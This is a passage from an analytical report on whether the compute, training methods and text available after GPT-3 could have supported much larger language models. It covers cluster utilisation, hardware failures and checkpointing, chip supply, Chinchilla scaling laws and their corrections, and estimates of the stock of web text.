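"Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM" compared the speed of two training methods on a GPT-3-sized model with a fixed batch size, and estimated how long each would take to train on 300 billion tokens. One method split the data, the model's layers, and the computation within each layer across chips. The other, ZeRO-3, split the data and had chips fetch parameters from one another as needed.

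| A100 chips | Three splits: teraflop/s per chip | Three splits: days | ZeRO-3: teraflop/s per chip | ZeRO-3: days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 153 | 84 | 144 | 90 |
| 768 | 149 | 43 | 88 | 74 |
| 1,536 | 141 | 23 | 44 | 74 |

Going from 768 chips to 1,536 saved no time with ZeRO-3, while using four times as many chips with the three splits trained the model 3.7 times as fast. The researchers, most of whom worked for Nvidia, were testing their own method, and they acknowledged that ZeRO-3 might scale better if combined with tensor parallelism. Still, the comparison shows how much chip buyers depended on software that few people could write.

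That software was new. The first *Megatron-LM* (2019) paper describes an 8.3-billion-parameter model on 512 GPUs, where each chip ran at 76% of the speed it reached alone. Narayanan and colleagues published their method in April 2021, eleven months after GPT-3, and released the code for free. Meta used part of it for OPT-175B. A firm trying to scale up in July 2020 would have had to work out most of this itself, as OpenAI had.

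### From chips to useful compute

Utilisation, the share of peak speed that chips deliver, determines how long a run takes:

$$\text{training time} = \frac{\text{training compute}}{\text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}}$$

At half the utilisation, a developer needs twice as many chips to finish on the same day.

In their largest test, Narayanan and colleagues ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s. Each chip reached 163 teraflop/s, or 52% of its peak. They timed the training steps and estimated that a full run on 450 billion tokens would take 84 days. But the 52% includes repeated work, because the chips discarded intermediate results to save memory and recalculated them later. This raised the operations per parameter per token from 6 to 8. Utilisation was about 39% if the repeated work is excluded.

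The 47% for OPT-175B probably includes the same repetition. In *OPT-175B*, Lockwood gives the run's total as 4.3 × 10²³ operations, whereas the usual rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ for a model of that size trained on 300 billion tokens. If so, useful utilisation would be about 35%, and training GPT-3 on Meta's A100s would take about 90 chip-years instead of 68.

| Model | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
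| GPT-3 (2020) | V100s, roughly 10,000 according to Narayanan and colleagues | 21% |
| Trillion-parameter test (2021) | 3,072 A100s | 52%, or 39% without repeated work |
| OPT-175B (2022) | 992 A100s | 47%, or about 35% without repeated work |
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPUs | About 46% |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 H100s | 38–41% |

The table refers to the largest of Meta's Llama 3 models, which has 405 billion parameters. The H100 is Nvidia's successor to the A100. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports utilisation of 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384, so doubling the cluster made training about 1.9 times as fast. Utilisation fell to 38% when Meta trained the model on very long passages, which it had to divide among chips in addition to the three other ways it split the work.

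Jones had wondered whether networking 500,000 chips was a serious constraint. Up to 16,384 chips, the loss of efficiency was modest, but keeping it modest took a lot of work. In *MegaScale* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance call communication the major bottleneck in large-scale training. They had chips exchange data while calculating, which raised utilisation by 6.2 percentage points. In tests on as many as 12,288 chips, this and other changes made training up to 1.34 times as fast as with Megatron-LM.

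Meta's chips had full bandwidth within groups of 3,072, but between groups the network could carry only a seventh of the traffic that the chips could generate. Engineers had to arrange the work so that little data crossed between groups. A single slow chip could also hold up thousands of others, so Meta built tools to find such chips. A run on 500,000 chips may still be possible, but a developer cannot assume that a method tuned for 16,000 will work at that scale.

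### How often a large run breaks down

All the chips have to finish a step before any of them can start the next, so one failure usually stops the whole run. The operators then replace the faulty machine and continue from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and everything else needed to resume training.

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures during Meta's training of OPT-175B led to at least 35 manual restarts over two months. Meta took more than 100 machines out of service, and the paper estimates that the run also restarted automatically at least 70 times. Lockwood calculates that the chips were working for only 52–59% of the time. Training lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, but at the best speed Meta reported, it needed only about 34 days. The 34-day figure probably understates how long the chips were running, because any slow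 period counts as time lost.

Some of the interruptions came from unstable training rather than hardware. The loss sometimes shot up, and Zhang and colleagues had to restart from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. They also changed the training algorithm in the middle of the run, then changed it back when progress stalled. Google had repeated loss spikes with PaLM, and responded by going back to a checkpoint and skipping some of the text. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes a similar remedy, skipping a billion tokens after each spike. By 2024 Meta saw few spikes with Llama 3 and never had to intervene because of one.

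Hardware failures continued. Meta recorded 466 interruptions to Llama 3's training in 54 days, of which 47 were planned. It traced about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, most often in the GPUs and their memory. The failure rate follows from the number of chips and the length of the period:

16,384 chips × 54 days × 24 hours ≈ 21.2 million chip-hours

21.2 million ÷ 419 ≈ 50,700 chip-hours per unexpected interruption

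If chips fail independently and every failure stops the run, the average time between interruptions is 50,700 hours divided by the number of chips. That is about 51 hours on 1,000 chips, 3 hours on 16,384, and 6 minutes on the 500,000 that Jones imagined.

Other records suggest that Llama 3's rate was good. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) collects several of these records, and *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on recovering from interruptions, gives a figure for jobs at Meta on 1,024 chips.

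| Run | Chips | Interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption | Time between interruptions on 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, an open multilingual model | 384 | 1–2 GPU failures a week | 32,000–65,000 | 4–8 minutes |
| OPT-175B | 992 | About 105 in 63 days | 14,000 | 1.7 minutes |
| Acme, a research cluster | Over 1,000 | One every 1–2 days | 24,000–48,000 | 3–6 minutes |
| Jobs at Meta | 1,024 | One every 7.9 hours | 8,100 | 1 minute |
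| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 50,700 | 6 minutes |

The failure figure in *BLOOM* (2022) covers only failed GPUs, whereas the one for OPT-175B covers all restarts due to hardware and is partly an estimate. Failures also depend on how well the server room is cooled. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), the source of the Acme records, reports that some training jobs raised the room's temperature by about 5°C and made GPUs overheat. Failures became much less frequent after the researchers improved the cooling.

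### Checkpoints and spare machines

An interruption costs the time it takes to restart, plus any work done since the last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces the lost work but takes time itself. If saving stops the run for $s$ seconds, a restart takes $r$ seconds, failures come every $M$ seconds on average and the developer saves every $t$ seconds, then

$$\text{share of time lost} \approx \frac{s}{t} + \frac{t}{2M} + \frac{r}{M}$$

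The best interval between saves is $\sqrt{2sM}$, where $s$ is the time a save takes and $M$ is the average time between failures. At Llama 3's failure rate, $M$ is about 11,100 seconds, so if saving takes 10 seconds, the developer should save about every 8 minutes. Saving and repeating lost work then each take about 2% of the time, and restarting takes 5% if each restart lasts 10 minutes. The total of just under 10% is consistent with Meta's report that training made useful progress more than 90% of the time.

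On 500,000 chips, the same method would not work. The run would break down every 6 minutes and take 10 minutes to restart, so it would usually fail again before it had started. To keep the loss at 10%, the developer would have to restart in about 20 seconds and save in a third of a second. Saving has already become much faster. At the speed Narayanan and colleagues reached, saving their trillion-parameter model would have taken about 50 seconds. The storage system for Llama 3 could write 2 terabytes a second, enough to save the model in about 3 seconds.

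Spare servers shorten restarts after a failure. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 60 servers with four spares, which added about 7% to the hardware. When a server failed, which happened almost every week, the team swapped in a spare and resumed from the latest checkpoint. Falcon's developers, who used 4,096 A100s, tested every chip with large multiplications each time they started the run, because many faulty chips gave no error message.

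Automation has done the most to make very large runs easier. Meta had to restart training of OPT-175B by hand at least 35 times on about 1,000 chips. Llama 3 trained on 16 times as many chips for nearly as long and needed significant manual intervention only three times. The two counts may use different standards, but that alone can't explain such a large improvement.

Developers can also avoid restarting everything. *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of recovery for training on Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States: the whole job, one machine, or one process on a machine. The slides include the line "At scale, failure is the default". By then, six years after GPT-3, frequent failures had become a routine engineering problem. Argonne's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a lecture for people who already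 use supercomputers, covers automatic restarts among the basics.

### Chips, buildings and power

Jones estimated that GPT-3 had used $5 million worth of V100s for a year, about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. Nvidia reported data-centre sales of $1.14 billion for the quarter that ended in April 2020 and $1.75 billion for the next, so the true share was between 0.3% and 0.4%. A run a hundred times larger would have needed $500 million worth of chips for a year, or 44% of sales in the April quarter. Finishing it in three months would have taken four times as many chips, worth $2 billion, which is more than Nvidia's data-centre sales in either quarter.

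Newer chips reduced the problem. These are the numbers needed to do a hundred times GPT-3's training in 90 days, at speeds that developers reached in practice:

| Chip | Useful teraflop/s per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| V100, as OpenAI used it | 26 | 156,000 |
| A100, as Narayanan and colleagues would train GPT-3 | 105 | 39,000 |
| H100, as Meta used it for Llama 3 | 400 | 10,000 |

A firm that waited for the H100 needed about one-fifteenth as many chips as a firm that used V100s, so it had far fewer failures and less networking to manage.

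New chips were scarce when demand was high. In September 2023 the chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, said that a shortage of capacity for packaging them would last about another year and a half. In early 2024 ByteDance was still building its large H100-generation clusters while Nvidia increased production. Even a customer with unlimited money could only outbid others for the existing supply, because adding production lines took more than a few months.

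Large clusters also need suitable buildings. Meta put about 24,600 H100s in one building and used up to 16,384 of them to train Llama 3. At 700 watts each, those 16,384 chips draw 11.5 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. When the chips all paused to save a checkpoint or all started up at once, the data centre's power use could change by tens of megawatts, which Meta said stretched the limits of the grid. A cluster of 500,000 H100s would fill about 20 such buildings and draw 350 megawatts for the chips alone.

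Firms have built large clusters quickly when they already had a site. In 2024 Elon Musk said his company xAI had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 122 days. The company used an old factory and brought in gas turbines because the grid could not supply enough power at first. *TrainMover* describes training jobs that span tens to hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so Jones's 500,000 chips are no longer far beyond what developers attempt.

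Foreman and colleagues point out that long training runs conflict with the way public supercomputers share out their time. The American government's INCITE programme favours jobs that use at least a fifth of a machine, which on Aurora means about 2,000 servers. A government may own enough chips for a very large run but be unable to give them to one team for three months without cancelling other research.

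### How much larger a run money could buy

Part of any budget goes to experiments. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says that experiments can use ten times as much compute as the final run. At that ratio, a $500 million budget would leave only about $45 million for the final run, nine times GPT-3's cost. But the ratio need not stay that high as models grow. For Llama 3, Meta fitted its scaling laws to runs of at most 10²² FLOP each, less than a thousandth of the final run's 3.8 × 10²⁵.

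A tenfold scale-up was feasible soon after GPT-3. The trillion-parameter model that Narayanan and colleagues tested would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, almost nine times as much as GPT-3. They could have trained it in about three months on a supercomputer Nvidia already had in April 2021. They had not shown that training could continue through three months of failures and loss spikes, and OPT-175B's troubles later that year suggest it would have taken longer. Even at half the speed, it would have taken less than six months.

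A hundredfold scale-up would have been much harder. Finishing the run in 90 days would have taken 39,000 A100s, nearly four times as many chips as OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and software that nobody had tested at that size. Meta's training run for Llama 3, about 120 times as large as GPT-3's, came four years later, with faster chips and much better ways to recover from failures.

Because of these barriers, a run on 500,000 chips was out of reach in 2020, and projects a hundred times larger would take years, not months as Jones forecast. The barriers still left a spending overhang of roughly ten times over the first year or so, and a larger one over a longer period.

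Engineering and supply alone probably did not require four years. Chip makers expand when they expect orders, and engineers learn to run large clusters by running them. If several firms had committed billions of dollars in 2020, the expansion and the learning would have happened sooner, though new factories and power supplies would still have taken years.

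## Whether existing compute already held stronger models

A developer who could not get more chips could still have trained a stronger model if the usual training method wasted compute. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind published evidence that the large language models of the time, including GPT-3, had too many parameters and had been trained on too little text. A smaller model trained on more text could do better with the same training compute. This is a method overhang, and the researchers published a formula that makes it possible to estimate its size.

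### Three ways to find the best split

A developer who halves the size of a model can train it on twice as much text for the same compute. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) used three methods to estimate which balance of model size and training text gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

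In the first, they trained models of many sizes, with four runs per size, the longest 16 times the length of the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the amount of training text used up to that point.

In the second, they fixed the compute in advance, at nine levels between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of different sizes at each level. A model that is too small can't make good use of the text, and one that is too large is trained on too little of it. The loss therefore forms a valley when plotted against model size, with the best size at the bottom.

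In the third, they fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the minimum loss. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters $N$ grows, and the third shrinks as the number of tokens $D$ grows.

| Method | Best number of parameters grows as | Best number of tokens grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Best run at each level of compute | $C^{0.50}$ | $C^{0.50}$ |
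| Bottom of each valley | $C^{0.49}$ | $C^{0.51}$ |
| Single formula | $C^{0.46}$ | $C^{0.54}$ |
| Kaplan and colleagues (2020) | $C^{0.73}$ | $C^{0.27}$ |

All three methods suggest that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times the compute, a developer should train a model 10 times larger on 10 times as much text. Under the rule from Kaplan and colleagues, the model would be 29 times larger and the text only 3.5 times longer.

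If parameters and training tokens grow in equal proportion, the ratio between them stays fixed. Hoffmann and colleagues put this ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. They estimated that 175 billion parameters would be the right size for a model trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, and that training it would take 12 times GPT-3's compute.

They also tested the two rules directly. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the older rule recommends a model of about 4.7 billion parameters and the newer one about 2.9 billion. They trained a model of roughly each size, and the smaller one finished with lower loss.

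### Why Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the older rule had been distorted mainly by the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, which leads to a lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, designed for 130 billion tokens, for all their runs. If they read off the loss after 10 billion tokens, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was higher than in a run planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that most of the earlier models had been small, many under 100 million parameters, whereas most of their own had over 500 million.

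Two papers from 2024 found that the learning-rate schedule had little to do with the difference between the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws. One of them, Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the difference to how the two teams counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embeddings, a table that turns each token into numbers the network can work with. Embeddings are a tiny share of the parameters in a model the size of GPT-3, but in a very small model they can outnumber all the others.

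Pearce and Song estimated that a model with $N$ non-embedding parameters has about $47{,}491 \times N^{1/3}$ embedding parameters. A model with 1 million non-embedding parameters then has 5.7 million in total, and a model with 1 billion has 1.05 billion. The larger model is about 180 times the size of the smaller one, but it appears to be 1,000 times the size if embeddings are left out. Leaving them out therefore makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

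To check this, Pearce and Song used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to generate artificial training curves for models in the range Kaplan and colleagues had studied, and excluded embedding parameters. The best model size then appeared to grow as $C^{0.74}$ to $C^{0.78}$, close to the older rule. They also trained five models with under 5 million parameters each and got an exponent of 0.49 with embedding parameters included and 0.74 without them.

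Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion by experiment. They reproduced the older result and then corrected its problems one at a time. (Kaplan and colleagues' measured exponent was 0.88, which they had adjusted to 0.73 to allow for their batch size.)

| Set-up | Best number of parameters grows as |
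|---|---|
| As in the 2020 study | $C^{0.86}$ |
| Also count the compute used by the network's last layer | $C^{0.70}$ |
| Also shorten the warm-up | $C^{0.60}$ |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run | $C^{0.57}$ |
| Instead keep the learning rate constant, but tune it and the batch size for each model size | $C^{0.52}$ |

The warm-up is the first part of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 study it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than some of the smallest models should have trained in total. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had thought essential, changed the exponent by only 0.03. On a second dataset, the fully tuned set-up gave an exponent of 0.50.

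Finding the mistake would have taken little compute. Porian and colleagues used about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for one set of runs with a fixed schedule, about 1/2,000 of GPT-3's training compute. Including their search for good settings, the total was about 1/1,000. But they already knew which answer they were checking, and a team that didn't would probably have needed larger runs to be convinced. Some of Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for a single model.

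### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their rule at full scale. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The team estimated with three methods that the best model for the same compute would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and called it Chinchilla.

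| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions, with five examples | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| LAMBADA, with no examples | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

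Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Its average was also higher than the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023, over a year later. But Gopher had already beaten their June 2022 forecast of 57.1%, so Chinchilla's better split of compute between model size and training data explains only part of why models beat the forecasts.

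The two models differed in more than the split. Chinchilla used an improved version of Gopher's training algorithm and a slightly different way of dividing text into tokens. It was also trained on more than four times as much text, which was more likely to include some of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues treated the two models' compute as equal, but by the usual rule Chinchilla used 17% more. These differences probably account for some of the improvement, but they seem too small to explain a gain of more than ten percentage points on BIG-bench, especially for a model a quarter of the size.

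Chinchilla and Gopher are the only pair of large models in the study. The most expensive experiments behind the second method used about a two-hundredth of Gopher's compute, so the rule depended on a long extrapolation that Hoffmann and colleagues checked at only one point. Later work mostly supports their results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tests the results under various changes to the analysis and concludes that the guidance holds up. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) is more critical, reporting systematic biases in the second method's fitted curves that can lead to errors when researchers extrapolate to larger models. These biases are a reason not to put much weight on the exact exponents.

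### What GPT-3's compute could have bought

With the values that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the formula for the loss is

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give

$$L = 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00$$

The shortage of text adds four times as much to the loss as the limited size of the model. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with 51 billion parameters on 1.02 trillion tokens:

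$$L = 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.18 = 1.96$$

The loss falls by only 0.04, but getting the same improvement another way would take a lot of compute. A developer could match GPT-3's loss of 2.00 by training a model with 32 billion parameters on about 640 billion tokens, which would take 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 39% of the compute OpenAI used.

The waste was greater in Megatron-Turing NLG, a model built by Microsoft and Nvidia. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes it as the largest model of its kind, with 530 billion parameters, but it was trained on only 270 billion tokens. It used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3, yet its loss under the formula is 1.99, hardly better than GPT-3's. With a better split between parameters and tokens, a developer could have reached that loss with 18% of the compute. Chinchilla used about a third less compute than Megatron-Turing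 NLG and beat it on three of the four common-sense tests for which both have scores.

These estimates depend on a formula whose published values contain errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' charts, then fitted the formula again. The published values fitted the points badly, partly because they were rounded. Writing 0.28 for an exponent of 0.2849 makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical run. The fitting program had also stopped before it found the best values, which one of the original researchers confirmed.

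There was a warning sign in the published formula, because it recommends about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, whereas the other two methods and Chinchilla itself point to 20. The corrected version agrees with them:

$$L = 1.82 + \frac{482.0}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.4}{D^{0.3658}}$$

It also makes the waste look smaller.

| | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's loss as trained | 2.00 | 2.01 |
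| Same compute at 20 tokens per parameter | 1.96 | 1.99 |
| Share of the compute needed to match GPT-3 | 39% | 61% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG's loss as trained | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Same compute at 20 tokens per parameter | 1.92 | 1.96 |
| Share of the compute needed to match it | 18% | 34% |

The published formula implies that OpenAI used about 2.6 times as much compute as it needed to reach GPT-3's loss, and that Microsoft and Nvidia used about 5.4 times as much as they needed to reach their own model's loss. The corrected formula lowers these factors to 1.6 and 2.9. The corrected figures are the better guess because that formula fits the data better, but Besiroglu and colleagues had only part of the data, which they read off a chart.

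Neither version can give GPT-3's true loss, because DeepMind trained its models on different text and tokenized it differently. For the same reason, the loss of 1.73 that OpenAI measured on its own text isn't comparable to the formula's 2.00. The estimates of waste assume that GPT-3's text would have followed the same pattern. That is plausible, because Hoffmann and colleagues found similar exponents for another collection of web pages (0.50 for parameters) and for computer code (0.53), but nobody has retrained GPT-3 to check.

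The formula also accounts only for the number of parameters and training tokens. It predicts losses just 0.01 apart for GPT-3 and Gopher, yet Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU and GPT-3 only 43.9%. Something else must have made Gopher much better at exam questions. Better training text is a likely explanation, though the scores can't confirm it. If text quality was the reason, OpenAI could have gained more from GPT-3's compute than a better split between parameters and tokens would have given it.

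### How much the method overhang was worth

Comparing Gopher with Chinchilla gives some idea of what lowering GPT-3's loss from 2.00 to 1.96 might have meant in practice. The published formula puts Gopher's loss at 1.99 and Chinchilla's at 1.94. Retraining GPT-3 with a better split of compute between model size and training data would have brought about 70% of that improvement, or a little over 60% on the corrected formula. If benchmark scores rise in proportion to the fall in loss, which is only a rough guide, GPT-3 might have gained about five points on MMLU and seven on BIG-bench. Users would have noticed the difference, but GPT-3 would still have been the same general kind of model.

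There was a method overhang in 2020. OpenAI could have trained a stronger model with the cluster and budget it had, if it had known how to divide its compute between model size and training data and had enough text.

The overhang was small compared with the runs Jones had in mind, which were 100 to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3's. A better split was equivalent to 1.6 to 2.6 times as much compute for GPT-3, and 2.9 to 5.4 times as much for the large model with the least efficient split. Once a model has the best split, developers can't gain any more by changing it. For GPT-3's compute, the lowest loss the published formula gives is 1.95, with about 25 billion parameters. Getting much lower would take more compute or a different kind of improvement.

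The gain was not unusually fast either. Hernandez and Brown had found that the compute needed for a given result in image recognition halved every 16 months. At that rate, reducing compute by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 would take 11 to 22 months. Hoffmann and colleagues published their paper 22 months after GPT-3, so their discovery looks like ordinary progress in methods rather than the release of a large hidden reserve. But the gain arrived all at once, and other laboratories could use it as soon as they had read the paper.

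The better split of GPT-3's compute between model size and data would also have required 1.02 trillion tokens of text, 3.4 times as many as OpenAI used. The formula assumes that little of that text is repeated. A developer with enough chips but too little text could have achieved only part of the gain.

### What would have happened to a run a hundred times larger

The method overhang would have mattered much more if a laboratory had acted on Jones's forecast in 2020. Following the older rule, it would have used a hundred times GPT-3's compute to train a model with 5 trillion parameters on about 1 trillion tokens. Under the newer rule, it should have used that compute to train a model with 510 billion parameters on about 10 trillion tokens.

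The published formula gives the first model a loss of 1.89 and the second 1.83. With the better split, the laboratory could have reached 1.89 with only about 8 times GPT-3's compute, so it would have wasted more than nine-tenths of a $500 million run. Under the corrected formula, it would have needed about 20 times GPT-3's compute and wasted four-fifths of the run. Both results extrapolate far beyond the models used to fit the formula, so they show only the direction and rough size of the effect. The waste grows with compute because the older rule moves further from the best split.

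Before March 2022, the best published advice would have led a rich developer to build a model roughly ten times too large, which weakens the case for spending the money at once. A developer running experiments on that scale might have discovered the error sooner, and the low cost of Porian and colleagues' experiments supports this. But a large budget did not guarantee that anyone would notice, since Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG with a lower ratio of text to parameters than GPT-3 had.

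The formula also changes the expected gain from more compute. The curve that Brown and colleagues fitted to GPT-3 had no floor, and it predicts that a hundredfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 20%. With a floor of 1.69, the same increase cuts the loss by 9%, from 2.00 for GPT-3 to 1.83, even with the better split of compute between model size and data. But ability may depend on the part of the loss above the floor, which would fall by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.14. Nobody knows whether the percentage fall in the total loss or in the part above the floor is the better guide to what the model could do.

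### Smaller models and more copies

A better split also makes a model easier to run. A 51-billion-parameter model would need less than a third as much compute per token as GPT-3 and would fit on 7 V100s instead of 22.

This increases the runtime overhang. The cluster that could train GPT-3 in 30 days could then run about 35,000 copies of it, or about 118,000 copies of the 51-billion-parameter model at the same speed. Each copy of the smaller model would be slightly more capable than GPT-3.

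Developers who expect heavy use have a reason to make models smaller still. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute, which excludes the compute needed to run the model later. On the corrected formula, a 26-billion-parameter model could match the loss of the 51-billion-parameter one if it trained on about 2.7 trillion tokens, or roughly 100 per parameter. Training would take 29% more compute, but each token it processed afterwards would take half as much. The smaller model would save compute overall once it had processed more than about 1.8 trillion tokens.

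According to Porian and colleagues, developers were increasingly training medium-sized models past the compute-optimal point by 2024. Large models have moved in the same direction. Meta's figures for the largest Llama 3 model, 405 billion parameters and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, imply about 15.6 trillion training tokens, or 39 per parameter. That model had fewer parameters than Megatron-Turing NLG but used 44 times as much compute. Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* had predicted a similar shift in May 2022, in which the parameter counts of ordinary transformers would stop growing after Google's PaLM and developers would instead train models of that size on enough text.

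## Whether there was enough data

According to the 2022 finding, large models needed about 20 tokens per parameter, so a very large run would require more than three times as much text as Jones had thought. Some readers concluded that text was now the limit, rather than money or chips. Whether they were right depends on how much usable text exists and how much a model gains from training on the same text again.

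### Ten trillion tokens and 130 million books

Jones assumed that training text should grow with the square root of compute. GPT-3 used 300 billion tokens, so a run with 1,000 times its compute would need

300 billion × √1,000 ≈ 9.5 trillion tokens,

which Jones rounded to 10 trillion. The square root comes from the rule that Kaplan and colleagues gave for avoiding overfitting. Their rule for using compute efficiently, which OpenAI followed for GPT-3, gives only about 1.9 trillion tokens. Jones used the more demanding rule and still didn't expect a shortage, because the world's 130 million books alone hold more than 10 trillion words.

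That figure can be checked against the text DeepMind collected for Chinchilla, which included 4 million books. Chinchilla's training used about 420 billion tokens from them, or three-quarters of what they contained. The books therefore averaged about 140,000 tokens each, and 130 million books of that length would hold about 18 trillion, so Jones's estimate was low, if anything. But DeepMind, which belongs to the same group as Google, had only 3% of those books. Jones thought gathering enough text would be easy once someone decided it was useful, and did not discuss scanning or copyright.

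At 20 tokens per parameter, the text needed for $C$ operations follows from the usual rule, $C = 6ND$, with $N = D/20$:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6} \times C}$$

| Compute compared with GPT-3 | OpenAI's rule in 2020 | Jones's square root | 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.56 trillion | 0.95 trillion | 3.2 trillion |
| 100 times | 1.0 trillion | 3 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 1,000 times | 1.9 trillion | 9.5 trillion | 32 trillion |
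| 10,000 times | 3.6 trillion | 30 trillion | 100 trillion |

Jones had the growth rate right but started from too low a figure, because GPT-3 was trained on too little text for its compute. Hoffmann and colleagues published similar numbers, including 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters and 216 trillion for one with 10 trillion parameters. They urged developers to put more effort into collecting text, but suspected that larger datasets would help only if the text was of high quality.

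### The argument that data had become the limit

In July 2022 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist published *chinchilla's wild implications*. The post argued that data, not model size, was now limiting language models, and that good text would soon run short.

Besiroglu and colleagues point out that the post relied on the values Hoffmann and colleagues had published for their loss formula. In that formula, extra parameters cannot remove the loss that comes from a lack of text, which is 0.25 for GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. Even a model with infinitely many parameters would then have a loss of

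$$L = 1.69 + 0 + 0.25 = 1.94$$

The formula gives the same loss for Chinchilla, a much smaller model trained on far more text. By this formula, developers who kept enlarging their models but still trained them on about 300 billion tokens could never have achieved a lower loss than Chinchilla's.

This result does not hold after Besiroglu and colleagues' correction to the formula. With their values, the infinitely large model reaches a loss of 1.95, slightly lower than Chinchilla's 1.98. More compute could therefore make up for having less text, but to match Chinchilla, a model trained on 300 billion tokens would need more than 2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times as much compute. This estimate also extends the formula far beyond the models used to fit it.

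The formula also doesn't estimate how much text is available. Developers were short of text in 2022 partly because the older rule had given them little reason to collect more.

### How much text the web holds

Four months after nostalgebraist's post, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

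Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in 2024, estimated the stock from the size of Google's index. They put the index at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token:

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The median estimate was slightly higher, at 510 trillion tokens, because the number of pages might be much larger than 250 billion. The 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages behind most open training datasets, holds about 130 trillion.

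Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues estimated from filtering experiments that developers could use 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. They multiplied the usable amount by 3 to 5 because developers can train a model on the same text several times. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable and the multiplier is four, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens.

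Training datasets had grown about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 had more than 10 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a compute-based projection in which growth slows after about 2030. They estimated that demand for training data would most likely reach the whole effective stock in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

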